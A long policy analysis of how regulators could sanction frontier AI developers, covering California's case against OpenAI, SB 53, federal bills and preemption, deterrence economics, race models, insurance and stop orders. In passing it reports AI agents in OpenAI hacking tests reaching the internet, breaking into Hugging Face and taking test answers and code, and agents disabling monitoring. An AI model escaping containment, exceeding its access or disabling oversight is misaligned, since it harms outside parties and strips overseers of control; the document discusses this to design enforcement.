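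Bonta most likely chose the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law over SB 53 because they offer a wider range of remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a court order a company to change its conduct, and nuisance law lets a court order it to remove the danger. If Bonta wins, a judge could regulate OpenAI's development work directly by requiring the company to isolate its hacking tests properly.

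The smaller penalty may also add up to more. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the total at $2,500 each would be $400,000. But California courts can count misleading communications separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising, after the trial judge counted individual brochures and other communications. If a judge found that OpenAI misled a million users and counted one violation for each, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. No judge has to go that far, but a developer would find it very hard to predict a penalty that could range from $400,000 to billions.

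SB 53's definitions are another obstacle. Under the 2025 text, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in, let alone the 50 or more incidents it did not disclose. A deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law requires the state to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public.

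Higher penalties would not fix this flaw in SB 53. An agent that escapes and does little damage is the warning a regulator most needs, but the definition excludes most such cases. California could require developers to report every unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was hurt.

The older laws have weaknesses too, especially nuisance law. A California appeals court accepted an ambitious use of it in 2017, holding three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected such a use in 2021, overturning a $465 million opioid judgment in part because it did not want courts to regulate products through nuisance law. OpenAI can make a similar argument and add that California's legislature has already decided what frontier developers owe the public. Bonta will also have to show that the public as a whole is in danger, although the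 best-documented victim is one company.

The deception claim looks stronger, because OpenAI made its promises in writing and its own account of the summer describes missed warnings. But such a claim covers only what a developer has promised. General laws can apply after an accident when no specific rule exists, but they do not give developers a clear rule to follow beforehand.

### What the federal bills would add

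No federal statute sets safety rules for training frontier models. The sanctions in the proposals before Congress range from daily fines to a power to keep a model off the market.

Senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Mark Warner of Virginia want to create a safety board, with penalties reported at up to $250,000 per violation per day. In October Schatz argued that Congress had to act before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). At $250,000 a day, a single violation would reach SB 53's maximum penalty after four days. If OpenAI had owed that daily amount from 26 May, when its agents first reached the internet, until 25 July, when it stopped using the main model, the total would have been about $15 million. That is a modest sum for OpenAI, but a daily penalty grows while a company hesitates, and on the night of 27 June it would have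 given the on-call staff's managers a reason to stop the test.

A Senate draft that became public in September goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Courts usually enforce a duty of care after somebody has suffered harm, whereas an authority can block a model before that happens, and the company cannot treat a block as a cost of doing business. If the power to block models covered only their release, though, it would not have stopped the July tests.

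Anthropic has proposed a narrower bill of its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. SB 53 uses roughly the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A threshold this high protects developers from an agency that wants to block models for minor or political reasons, but it would also have made the Hugging Face case hard to bring. The agents in that case took test answers and code, so the Commerce Department would have had to argue that the same behaviour could cause a disaster next time.

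The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced in the House in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed another framework, and House members proposed their own plans in November. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit some systems.

The number of proposals shows considerable interest, some of it bipartisan. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive bill, Barmann noted, but it had not passed by mid-November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. For now, developers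 have no reason to expect a penalty under any of these proposals.

### Would federal law override the states?

The Senate draft would override, or preempt, state AI laws. The Trump administration and its allies had already tried to restrict those laws by other means. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, members of Congress considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

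President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported. States that resist could lose federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act anyway. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

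There are good arguments for a single national law. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and fifty sets of reporting deadlines would add legal work without improving safety. A federal agency could also hire technical staff that most attorneys general cannot afford, and it could use classified information about cyberattacks. A state court that ordered OpenAI to change its testing would in effect set policy for the whole country.

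But preemption would replace existing state laws with a federal system that does not yet exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other organisations behind the September letter want Congress to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go beyond it. They warn against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The Senate draft could be a good trade, because the power to block a model is, on paper, a much heavier sanction than a $1 million penalty, but not if the federal authority never used that power, since no state could act in its place.

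Developers disagree about how state laws should develop. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the one before. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, then backed stronger bills in New York and Illinois, and supported language in Massachusetts that would require independent evaluation of catastrophic risks. OpenAI prefers what its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism", in which the states converge on one standard. Convergence would give developers most of the benefit of a national law, but it could also keep every state at the level of SB 53, which doesn't require audits.

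Congress could reduce the risk by delaying preemption until a federal enforcement body has staff and rules in force. New York's statute contains a more limited version of this idea. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the state's new office can accept a federal law or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting rule if it is meant to address catastrophic risk, and must withdraw that acceptance if the conditions no longer hold.

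Preemption might not end California's lawsuit. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, SB 53 would no longer apply, but the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law probably still would because they cover every business. If Congress instead barred states from regulating model development under any law, OpenAI could ask the court to dismiss much of the case.

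## How large must a fine be to deter an AI developer?

The maximum fines for breaking AI development rules range from $1 million per violation in California to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. Whether either amount deters a developer depends on how much the developer gains from the violation and how likely it is to have to pay.

Economists usually analyse this with a method that goes back to Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that offenders weigh benefits and costs much as everyone else does. People commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off. Suppose a company cares only about its average outcome, gains G from a violation and pays a fine F with probability p. The expected penalty is then p × F, and the fine deters if

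p × F > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

If the chance of paying is one in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the gain from breaking the rule. This assumes that the company keeps its gain even when it pays, which is realistic for a developer that has already trained the model.

### The risk of fining companies that obey

Authorities also make mistakes. An inspector may misread a log, or a court may find a breach where the rule was unclear. Let q be the probability that a company pays the fine although it obeyed, and V the value to the company of operating under the rules. Obeying is then worth V − qF, and breaking the rule is worth V + G − pF. This gives two bounds on the fine:

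- Breaking the rule must be worth less than obeying it, so F > G/(p − q).
- Obeying must be worth more than leaving the business, so F < V/q.

The lower bound rises with q because a company that risks a fine even when it complies has less reason to comply. If p and q are equal, the company is as likely to be fined for complying as for breaking the rules, so no fine is large enough to deter it.

As an illustration, take a violation worth $4 billion to a company whose lawful business is worth $60 billion, with a 5% chance of a wrongful fine. The smallest fine that deters depends heavily on p:

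| Probability that a violator pays (p) | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8.9 billion |
| 0.2 | $27 billion |
| 0.1 | $80 billion |
| 0.06 | $400 billion |

The upper bound matters more if the company can leave. It is $1,200 billion in every row, which seems too high to be a problem. But suppose V is only $2 billion, because the developer does little business in the country that sets the fine. The upper bound is then $40 billion, while at p = 0.1 the lower bound is still $80 billion. Any fine large enough to deter violations would also drive out companies that obey. The country could solve this by catching more violators or making fewer mistakes, but not by changing the fine.

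A company's wealth also limits how large a fine can be. If the $60 billion business is everything the owners have, no authority can collect $80 billion from them. If the authority takes everything instead, then at p = 0.1 a company that breaks the rule has a 90% chance of keeping $64 billion, worth $57.6 billion on average, while a company that obeys has a 95% chance of keeping $60 billion, worth $57 billion. The threat of losing everything would not deter the violation until p reached about 0.11.

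An authority can also take back the gain, as California is trying to do by demanding that OpenAI surrender any profits from its alleged violations. In the example, this halves the additional fine needed at p = 0.5, from $8.9 billion to $4.4 billion. At p = 0.1, the fine falls only from $80 billion to $72 billion, because most violators would still keep their gains.

### Would the existing ceilings be enough?

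OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). At that revenue, the EU's ceiling would be $390 million. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.05, a fine of that size deters only violations worth less than about $176 million. Revenue in this industry grows fast, but even a tenfold increase would raise the ceiling to only $3.9 billion, less than the $4 billion gain in the example.

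A fine capped at 3% of revenue can reach $8.9 billion only if the company's revenue is at least about $300 billion. Alphabet's revenue is roughly that large because its advertising business counts towards the cap along with its AI. The EU could just about deter Google from a violation worth $4 billion, but not a rival that has far less revenue and as much to gain.

Under the same assumptions, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation deters a gain of up to $450,000. The state would need about 8,900 separate violations to reach $8.9 billion. It would need about 3.6 million under the older law that it is using against OpenAI, which carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

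However, a fine far smaller than $4 billion would deter many violations. If properly isolating a hacking test costs $10 million in engineers' time and idle chips, a fine of about $22 million is enough at p = 0.5. The EU's maximum fine would be enough even if only 8% of violators paid it. So the EU can probably deter a developer from skipping cheap precautions, if the AI Act covers those precautions and the Commission finds some of the violations. California's $1 million fine is too small to do even this, unless a court counts the conduct as many violations.

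A developer could plausibly gain billions of dollars from a violation that let it release a much better model months before its rivals. OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025 averaged more than $3 billion per quarter. Investors' expectations can make the gain even larger. Trout notes that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, roughly 75 times its revenue in the previous year. A violation that raised this valuation by 1% would have been worth $3 billion to the owners. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for fining a company whose investors are paying mostly for future profits.

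Lawmakers could instead base the fine on harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that if the probability of detection is fixed, the best fine equals the harm divided by that probability. If a violation causes $10 million of harm and half of all violators are caught, the fine should be $20 million. A company that gains more than $10 million would still break the rule, and in this theory it should, because the gain exceeds the harm.

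That reasoning suits AI development less well than it suits a factory whose pollution has a known cost, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a badly isolated test. If lawmakers want a rule obeyed in every case, the developer's gain from breaking it is the better starting point for the fine. The developer knows this figure much better than the authority does, but the developer's internal estimates of what a delay would cost could help the authority set the fine.

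Fines on companies have historically been low by either standard. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 study in which monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33% of the harm the companies had caused. The study left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the companies' total costs were higher.

### Is it better to catch more violators or to fine them more?

Inspectors cost money and a higher fine costs the state almost nothing, so governments are tempted to catch few offenders and punish them severely. Becker's theory supports this to a point. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving p and doubling F leaves deterrence unchanged and saves on enforcement. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. A court asked to approve an $80 billion fine would probably demand stronger proof than for an $80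 million one, which would lower p.

Wrongful fines are a further reason to prefer better detection to larger fines. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the necessary fine from $80 billion to $27 billion, because deterrence depends on the difference between p and q, which triples from 0.05 to 0.15. Doubling the fine only doubles its deterrent effect, and it also doubles the expected cost to companies that obey the rules.

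In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin also concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Becker had cited early evidence of the same pattern in American data on seven serious crimes, and inferred from it that offenders like taking risks.

This research is mostly about individuals, police patrols and the length of prison sentences. The severity of a penalty should matter more to a frontier developer, which has lawyers who can look it up, than to someone who steals on impulse and may have no idea what sentence to expect. The parallel may be closer for delay, since a manager who must release a model this month has little reason to worry about a fine that a court might confirm in four years.

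Evidence from pollution control is more relevant to AI developers. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. The fine deterred other mills almost as much as the mill that paid it, which suggests that managers had learned that the regulator was willing to act. Sanctions without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect.

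There are few frontier developers, and all would hear if one were fined, so the Commission's first fine under the AI Act could deter more than its size suggests. But the comparison with American mills is limited, because mills regularly measure and report their own discharges, and a regulator can often see a violation in the data. There is no similar routine measurement of how well a developer isolates its tests. A mill also gains much less from exceeding a discharge limit than a developer might gain from winning a race.

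A small fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six day-care centres in Haifa introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, with no such increase at four centres that had no fine. Lateness stayed at the higher level after the six centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, but after the fine was introduced they saw lateness as a service they could buy.

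The effect should be weaker for companies, which are already used to putting a price on things, but it could still occur inside a developer. A safety researcher who objects to a shortcut because it is illegal may be less persuasive once a colleague points out that the maximum penalty is $1 million. The experiment tested only a tiny, flat fine, so it isn't evidence that a large one would backfire. It does suggest that a penalty far below the gain from breaking a rule could be worse than no penalty, if companies would otherwise follow the rule because they feel bound by it.

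### What changes when developers are racing?

The calculation so far takes the gain from a violation as given, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled two companies competing to dominate a market through AI. In each round, a company either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost c, and a company that skips them moves faster, at speed s instead of 1. The two companies share each round's market income, b, in proportion to their speeds. With c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5, each company earns the following per round:

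| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Company plays unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The winner of the race also receives a prize of 10,000. A race between safe companies lasts about 100 rounds, so the prize is worth about 100 per round, far more than the market income. But unsafe play may cause a disaster, and the company responsible then loses everything.

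Under the model's formulas, at a disaster risk of 0.6, each company earns an average of 51 per round if both play safe and about 31 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, it earns about 61 and its rival earns 0.6. Each company therefore has a reason to play unsafe, although both would earn more if both played safe.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of such companies, which tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. With a speed advantage of 1.5, there are three ranges of disaster risk:

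- Above 0.78, the companies learn to play safe without any sanctions, because unsafe play is too likely to ruin them.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, they end up playing unsafe even though they would earn more if all played safe.
- Below 0.33, they play unsafe and earn more by doing so.

Sanctions are useful only in the middle range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. This zone runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed advantage, so both boundaries rise as s grows.

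In the model, a safe company can sanction an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but loses some speed itself. Such sanctions reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone, especially when they slowed the rival a lot and the safe company only a little. Sanctions of this kind also suppressed unsafe play at low disaster risks, where it counts as useful innovation in the model. Rewarding safe companies with extra speed avoided this side effect, but was usually no better than punishment in the dilemma zone.

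Han and colleagues' findings held up when they added a chance in each round that an unsafe company would be caught and lose all its income for that round. Losing one round's income barely matters to a company competing for a prize worth thousands of rounds' income. A fine based on current turnover has the same weakness if the developer expects the winner to take most of a much larger future market.

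The warning about over-regulation is less convincing, because it comes from a model in which only companies' earnings count and a disaster harms only the company that caused it. If an AI disaster also hurts the public, some of the risk-taking that counts as useful in the model would be harmful, and sanctions would be justified at lower levels of risk. Nobody has measured the disaster risk or the speed advantage for real developers, so a government cannot use the model to determine which of the three ranges it is in.

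In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a sanction that works without this knowledge. In their model, two companies can agree before the race to develop AI safely, and only a company that agrees and then cheats can be punished. A company that refuses can take risks without punishment, but companies willing to commit also take risks when their rival refuses, so a company can't gain an advantage over a careful competitor by refusing.

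In the simulations, companies openly refused to commit and took risks when the disaster risk was low. In the dilemma zone, unsafe play was less common than under punishment alone in most cases tested, whether a rival or an outside institution imposed the sanction. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) finds that unconditional sanctions suppress useful risk-taking, whereas sanctions tied to commitments avoid this. The sanction still has to hurt, because weak punishment allowed companies to sign commitments and then cheat.

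California's SB 53 resembles this arrangement in one respect, since it punishes large developers for breaking safety frameworks they wrote themselves. The White House accord has commitments but no sanctions, which would encourage cheating in the model. In the simulations, refusing to commit is unattractive because careful companies respond by dropping their own precautions. Neither SB 53 nor the accord includes this threat, which would be an alarming way to enforce safety if the public would also be harmed by the resulting disaster.

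### Paying inspectors for vigilance

All these calculations depend on somebody detecting violations, and inspectors respond to incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to private regulators, which a government licenses and AI companies must hire. A regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. The companies see which it chose before they decide how safe to be.

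In the model, paying such a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches fails, because a good regulator deters the companies it watches and so earns no bounty. It then stops investing in good detection, and the companies return to unsafe development. Bova and colleagues propose a "vigilant incentive" instead, which pays every regulator by default and withdraws the payment if the regulator misses a violation it should have found. This works if the payment is larger than the extra cost of good detection.

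In Bova and colleagues' main simulations, a good regulator detected unsafe companies with a probability of 0.6. At about this rate, companies acted safely in roughly the cases where safety was beneficial overall within the model, while higher rates also deterred risks that were useful within it. The figure is an optimum for the model, not an estimate of what inspectors can achieve. It assumes that a detected company is slowed to half the speed of a safe one, and a harsher penalty would allow a lower detection rate. When the simulations included large harms to the public, over-regulation mattered much less and higher detection rates became worthwhile.

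They also compared this market with a government regulator that detected violations at a constant rate. The regulator eliminated unsafe play throughout the dilemma zone, but it also punished far more of the risk-taking that counts as useful in the model. This extra punishment is a weaker argument against direct regulation for a government that is mainly worried about harm to the public.

Illinois could apply the idea to the annual audits it will require from 2028, by making auditors repay their fees if a violation they should have found comes to light later. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract would then have a financial reason to look closely. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the government to be able to discover missed violations on its own.

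### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and it has no financial reason to worry about the part it cannot pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $60 billion can lose at most $60 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $0.6 billion on average. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer has a financial reason to go without it. The threat of a court awarding the full $500 billion would not change this, because the developer does not have the money.

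Polinsky and Shavell describe a partial solution, punishing the dangerous act before any harm occurs. Their example is a chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The state can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using it at all. Both fines deter equally well if the owner can pay them, but many more owners can pay $1 million.

The same approach works for the developer. Skipping the safeguard saves it $1 billion but costs it $0.6 billion in added risk, so it gains a net $0.4 billion. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.05, a fine of about $0.9 billion for the missing safeguard is enough to deter it, and a $60 billion company can pay that. This is a strong argument for fining developers when they break development rules, rather than holding them liable only after an accident.

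Regulators have to impose the fine before the disaster, and the law has to specify the right safeguard. If nobody knows which precaution would work, the law can't require it, so regulators have no breach to punish beforehand. After a disaster that kills everyone or destroys the institutions that enforce the law, nobody would remain to collect a penalty. A developer that cares only about money would treat such a disaster the same as an ordinary bankruptcy.

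Trout asked whether AI developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. This assessment uses finances from mid-2025, and both companies may be able to raise more now. Even the largest developers might be unable to pay a bill of $500 billion.

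Trout came to doubt that this is the industry's main problem, after arguing in earlier work that it was. The leaders of these companies say the race to build AI as smart as humans will decide the future of humanity. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents.

This points to a limit on fines that is unrelated to wealth. If a developer thinks winning is worth $1 trillion and a violation raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, it expects to gain $100 billion from the violation. The fine would have to exceed $220 billion even at p = 0.5. Fines can make ordinary corner-cutting unprofitable, but they deter poorly when a company thinks it is close to winning a prize that large.

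### Would insurance, bonds or the nuclear model help?

#### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. Insurers would charge more for riskier conduct, so a developer would pay for part of the risk every year instead of counting on bankruptcy to limit its losses. If the annual chance of a disaster is 1%, cover of $20 billion would cost at least $200 million a year. A developer that convinced its insurer it had halved the risk could save $100 million a year.

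The best evidence for this is the economist Judson Boomhower's study of a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Environmental outcomes improved substantially among small producers, and much of their production shifted to larger companies with better records. The rule worked partly by pushing out companies that could not have paid for the damage they risked causing. In AI, the same effect might remove a few reckless start-ups, but it would also leave the market to the largest companies.

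Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once somebody else bears the loss. Insurers can counter it with inspections, conditions and deductibles. Trout expects this to work for catastrophic AI risks if the law encourages a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it insures. Competing insurers might underprice the risk to win customers, as insurers have done in other industries. The law would also have to stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

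The main weakness of compulsory insurance is that it would cover little of the largest losses, since $20 billion of cover would pay for only 4% of a $500 billion disaster. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the worst things that AI could cause. Insurers have no claims history to help them price a disaster that has never happened. Compulsory insurance therefore seems useful for accidents that cost up to tens of billions of dollars, mainly because it would give a well-funded outsider a reason to inspect developers.

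#### Bonds

A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. Because the authority already holds the money, it can collect even if the company goes bankrupt or moves its assets abroad. But a bond doesn't make violations more likely to be detected, and it has to be as large as the fine it replaces, which is $8.9 billion in the example at the start with p = 0.5. If the company could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, the bond would cost it almost $900 million a year even if it never broke a rule.

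Large companies could afford such a bond, but most start-ups could not. A bond that rises with the computing power used in training would be fairer, since a small developer would deposit little until it approached the frontier. Bonds look most useful for violations that an authority can establish quickly, such as exceeding a compute threshold. If the parties spend years in court over whether a breach occurred, the developer benefits from the violation in the meantime.

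#### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry combines insurance with special liability rules. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI developers. Liability would be strict, so a developer would pay even if it was not at fault. It would also be exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. Finally, it would be capped, because insurers cannot offer unlimited cover. These rules would apply only to events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have.

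Strict liability has an advantage in a field where nobody agrees on the right precautions. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a court applying it has to establish only the harm, whereas a court looking for fault must also decide what the company should have done. Exclusive liability would help in cases like Anthropic's, where models got online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Anthropic would have had to pay for any catastrophe that followed, whoever made the mistake, so it would have had good reason to check the partner's set-up.

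The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that a company's wealth already limits its liability in practice, so a cap set well above that level, with compulsory insurance, would improve on the current situation. Raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and would mainly cause them to do less. But the public may want developers to do less of an activity that could cause more than $200 billion of damage, and victims would have to bear any damage above the cap or turn to the government.

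In the nuclear industry, much of the benefit seems to come from inspection. Insurers pool their capacity, send specialised engineers to the plants and share their recommendations with the operators. The operators also run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. An AI equivalent with access to OpenAI's alerts in May and June might have taken them to the board before the attack on Hugging Face.

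That episode also shows how much the nuclear system relies on the state. The institute's warnings carried weight partly because a federal regulator could shut a plant down. Nuclear plants cannot move abroad, and the United States has only a few dozen sites to inspect. Frontier developers have no comparable federal regulator and can run their models in data centres in many countries. Insurance and strict liability could add money and expertise to an enforcement system for AI, but the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect them to replace one.

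## Which sanctions can stop an AI project?

A fine won't deter a developer that values the violation more than the expected penalty. An authority can instead take away something the developer needs to continue, such as permission, customers, chips or the model itself. The authority then doesn't have to estimate the developer's gain, because a halted training run produces no model, whether that model would have been worth $4 billion or $1 trillion. Stopping the project also works on companies that never expected punishment or care more about winning than about money, which fines deter least. Somebody still has to detect the violation, and if training has already ended, the authority must deal with a finished model.

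However, wrongly stopping a project is harder to undo than a wrongful fine, because a court can refund the fine with interest but cannot restore the lost time. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron affair. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

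A simple calculation shows how sure an authority should be before it acts. Let r be the probability that a project is dangerous, H the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping a project that was in fact safe. A stop is worthwhile on average if

r × H > (1 − r) × C, or equivalently r > C/(C + H).

Suppose H is $50 billion. A two-week halt that costs $500 million, about two weeks of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, is worthwhile if r is above 1%. Permanently closing a company worth $60 billion is worthwhile only if r is above 55%. An authority can therefore order a short, reversible stop on much weaker evidence than it needs for a permanent one.

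### Stop orders

A stop order requires a developer to halt a training run, a test or the internal use of a model. No American or EU authority has clear power to issue one just because a developer broke a development rule. The European Commission's powers mainly concern the market. An American court could order a halt while a lawsuit is pending, but a state attorney general would normally have to show that the state was likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm.

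Mining law allows faster action. Under a 1977 federal statute, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in an American mine can order the miners out immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. An inspector with that power at OpenAI could have halted the ExploitGym tests on 27 June, when the alarm went off.

Pausing a training run destroys little work, because developers regularly save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. The pause mainly delays the project and leaves chips idle. A developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $4.8 million a day, less whatever it saves by giving the chips other work.

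An order that covers only training would let staff keep using existing models to build the next one. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A stop order may therefore have to cover internal use too, which is harder to check because a finished model can run on a few servers.

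A developer could evade an order to stop a training run by moving the run to a partner's data centre, restarting it under another name, or splitting it into parts that each stay below a compute threshold. The authority could close some of these gaps by forbidding anyone from doing training that starts from the stopped model or uses its outputs.

### How quickly can a developer stop?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. On 18 August that year, after the July halt of its main model, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

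A developer that received a stop order could therefore hardly argue that compliance was technically impossible. The delay in the summer came from people, who took four weeks after the alarm of 27 June to decide to halt the main model.

The 35 seconds apply only to stopping a model's new output. Programs that agents have already placed on outside servers keep running, and so does any stolen copy of the model. Withdrawing a public product is harder than halting a test, because a hospital or a bank may rely on the product. OpenAI reported the figure itself, and an authority could check it with an unannounced drill. Agents inside OpenAI have already disabled monitoring, so the halt system must be out of the models' reach, with a manual power cutoff as a backup.

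### Licences, markets and public contracts

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, and the authority can suspend that permission until the developer shows that it is fit to continue. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had slept on duty. The commission did not need to calculate how much the owner had saved through lax supervision before it ordered the shutdown, which lasted about two years.

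US agencies must normally give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing a licence, except in cases of wilful violation or risk to public safety. Frontier AI developers hold no such licence today. *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a model bill drafted in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill would create a permit system, hardware monitoring and emergency powers, all run by a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. Suspending a licence would still allow activity below the licensing threshold, so a developer could respond by making smaller models more capable.

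Excluding a developer from a market can take effect quickly, but it doesn't stop training, internal use or sales elsewhere. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI promptly blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. The authority did not announce its €15 million fine in the case until December 2024. Some Italians got around the block with software that hid their location. An exclusion order can be even less effective against a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone may already have a copy.

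A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violators, according to CongressDocket. In its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, called the bill a great first step but objected that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. Market sanctions have the same gap.

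Barring a developer from public contracts is usually too weak a sanction to stop a project. An American agency can bar a contractor from federal work, generally for up to three years, but federal rules allow this only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1.5% of the revenue the company projected for that year. A barred developer would keep its other customers and might still reach some agencies through a cloud company that resells its models.

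### Cutting off computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A cloud provider could cut off a developer within minutes by revoking its credentials. No American statute gives a safety regulator the power to order this against a domestic developer, so Congress would have to create it. The order would have to cut off the servers used for training and leave the ones that run existing products, or every customer would lose service.

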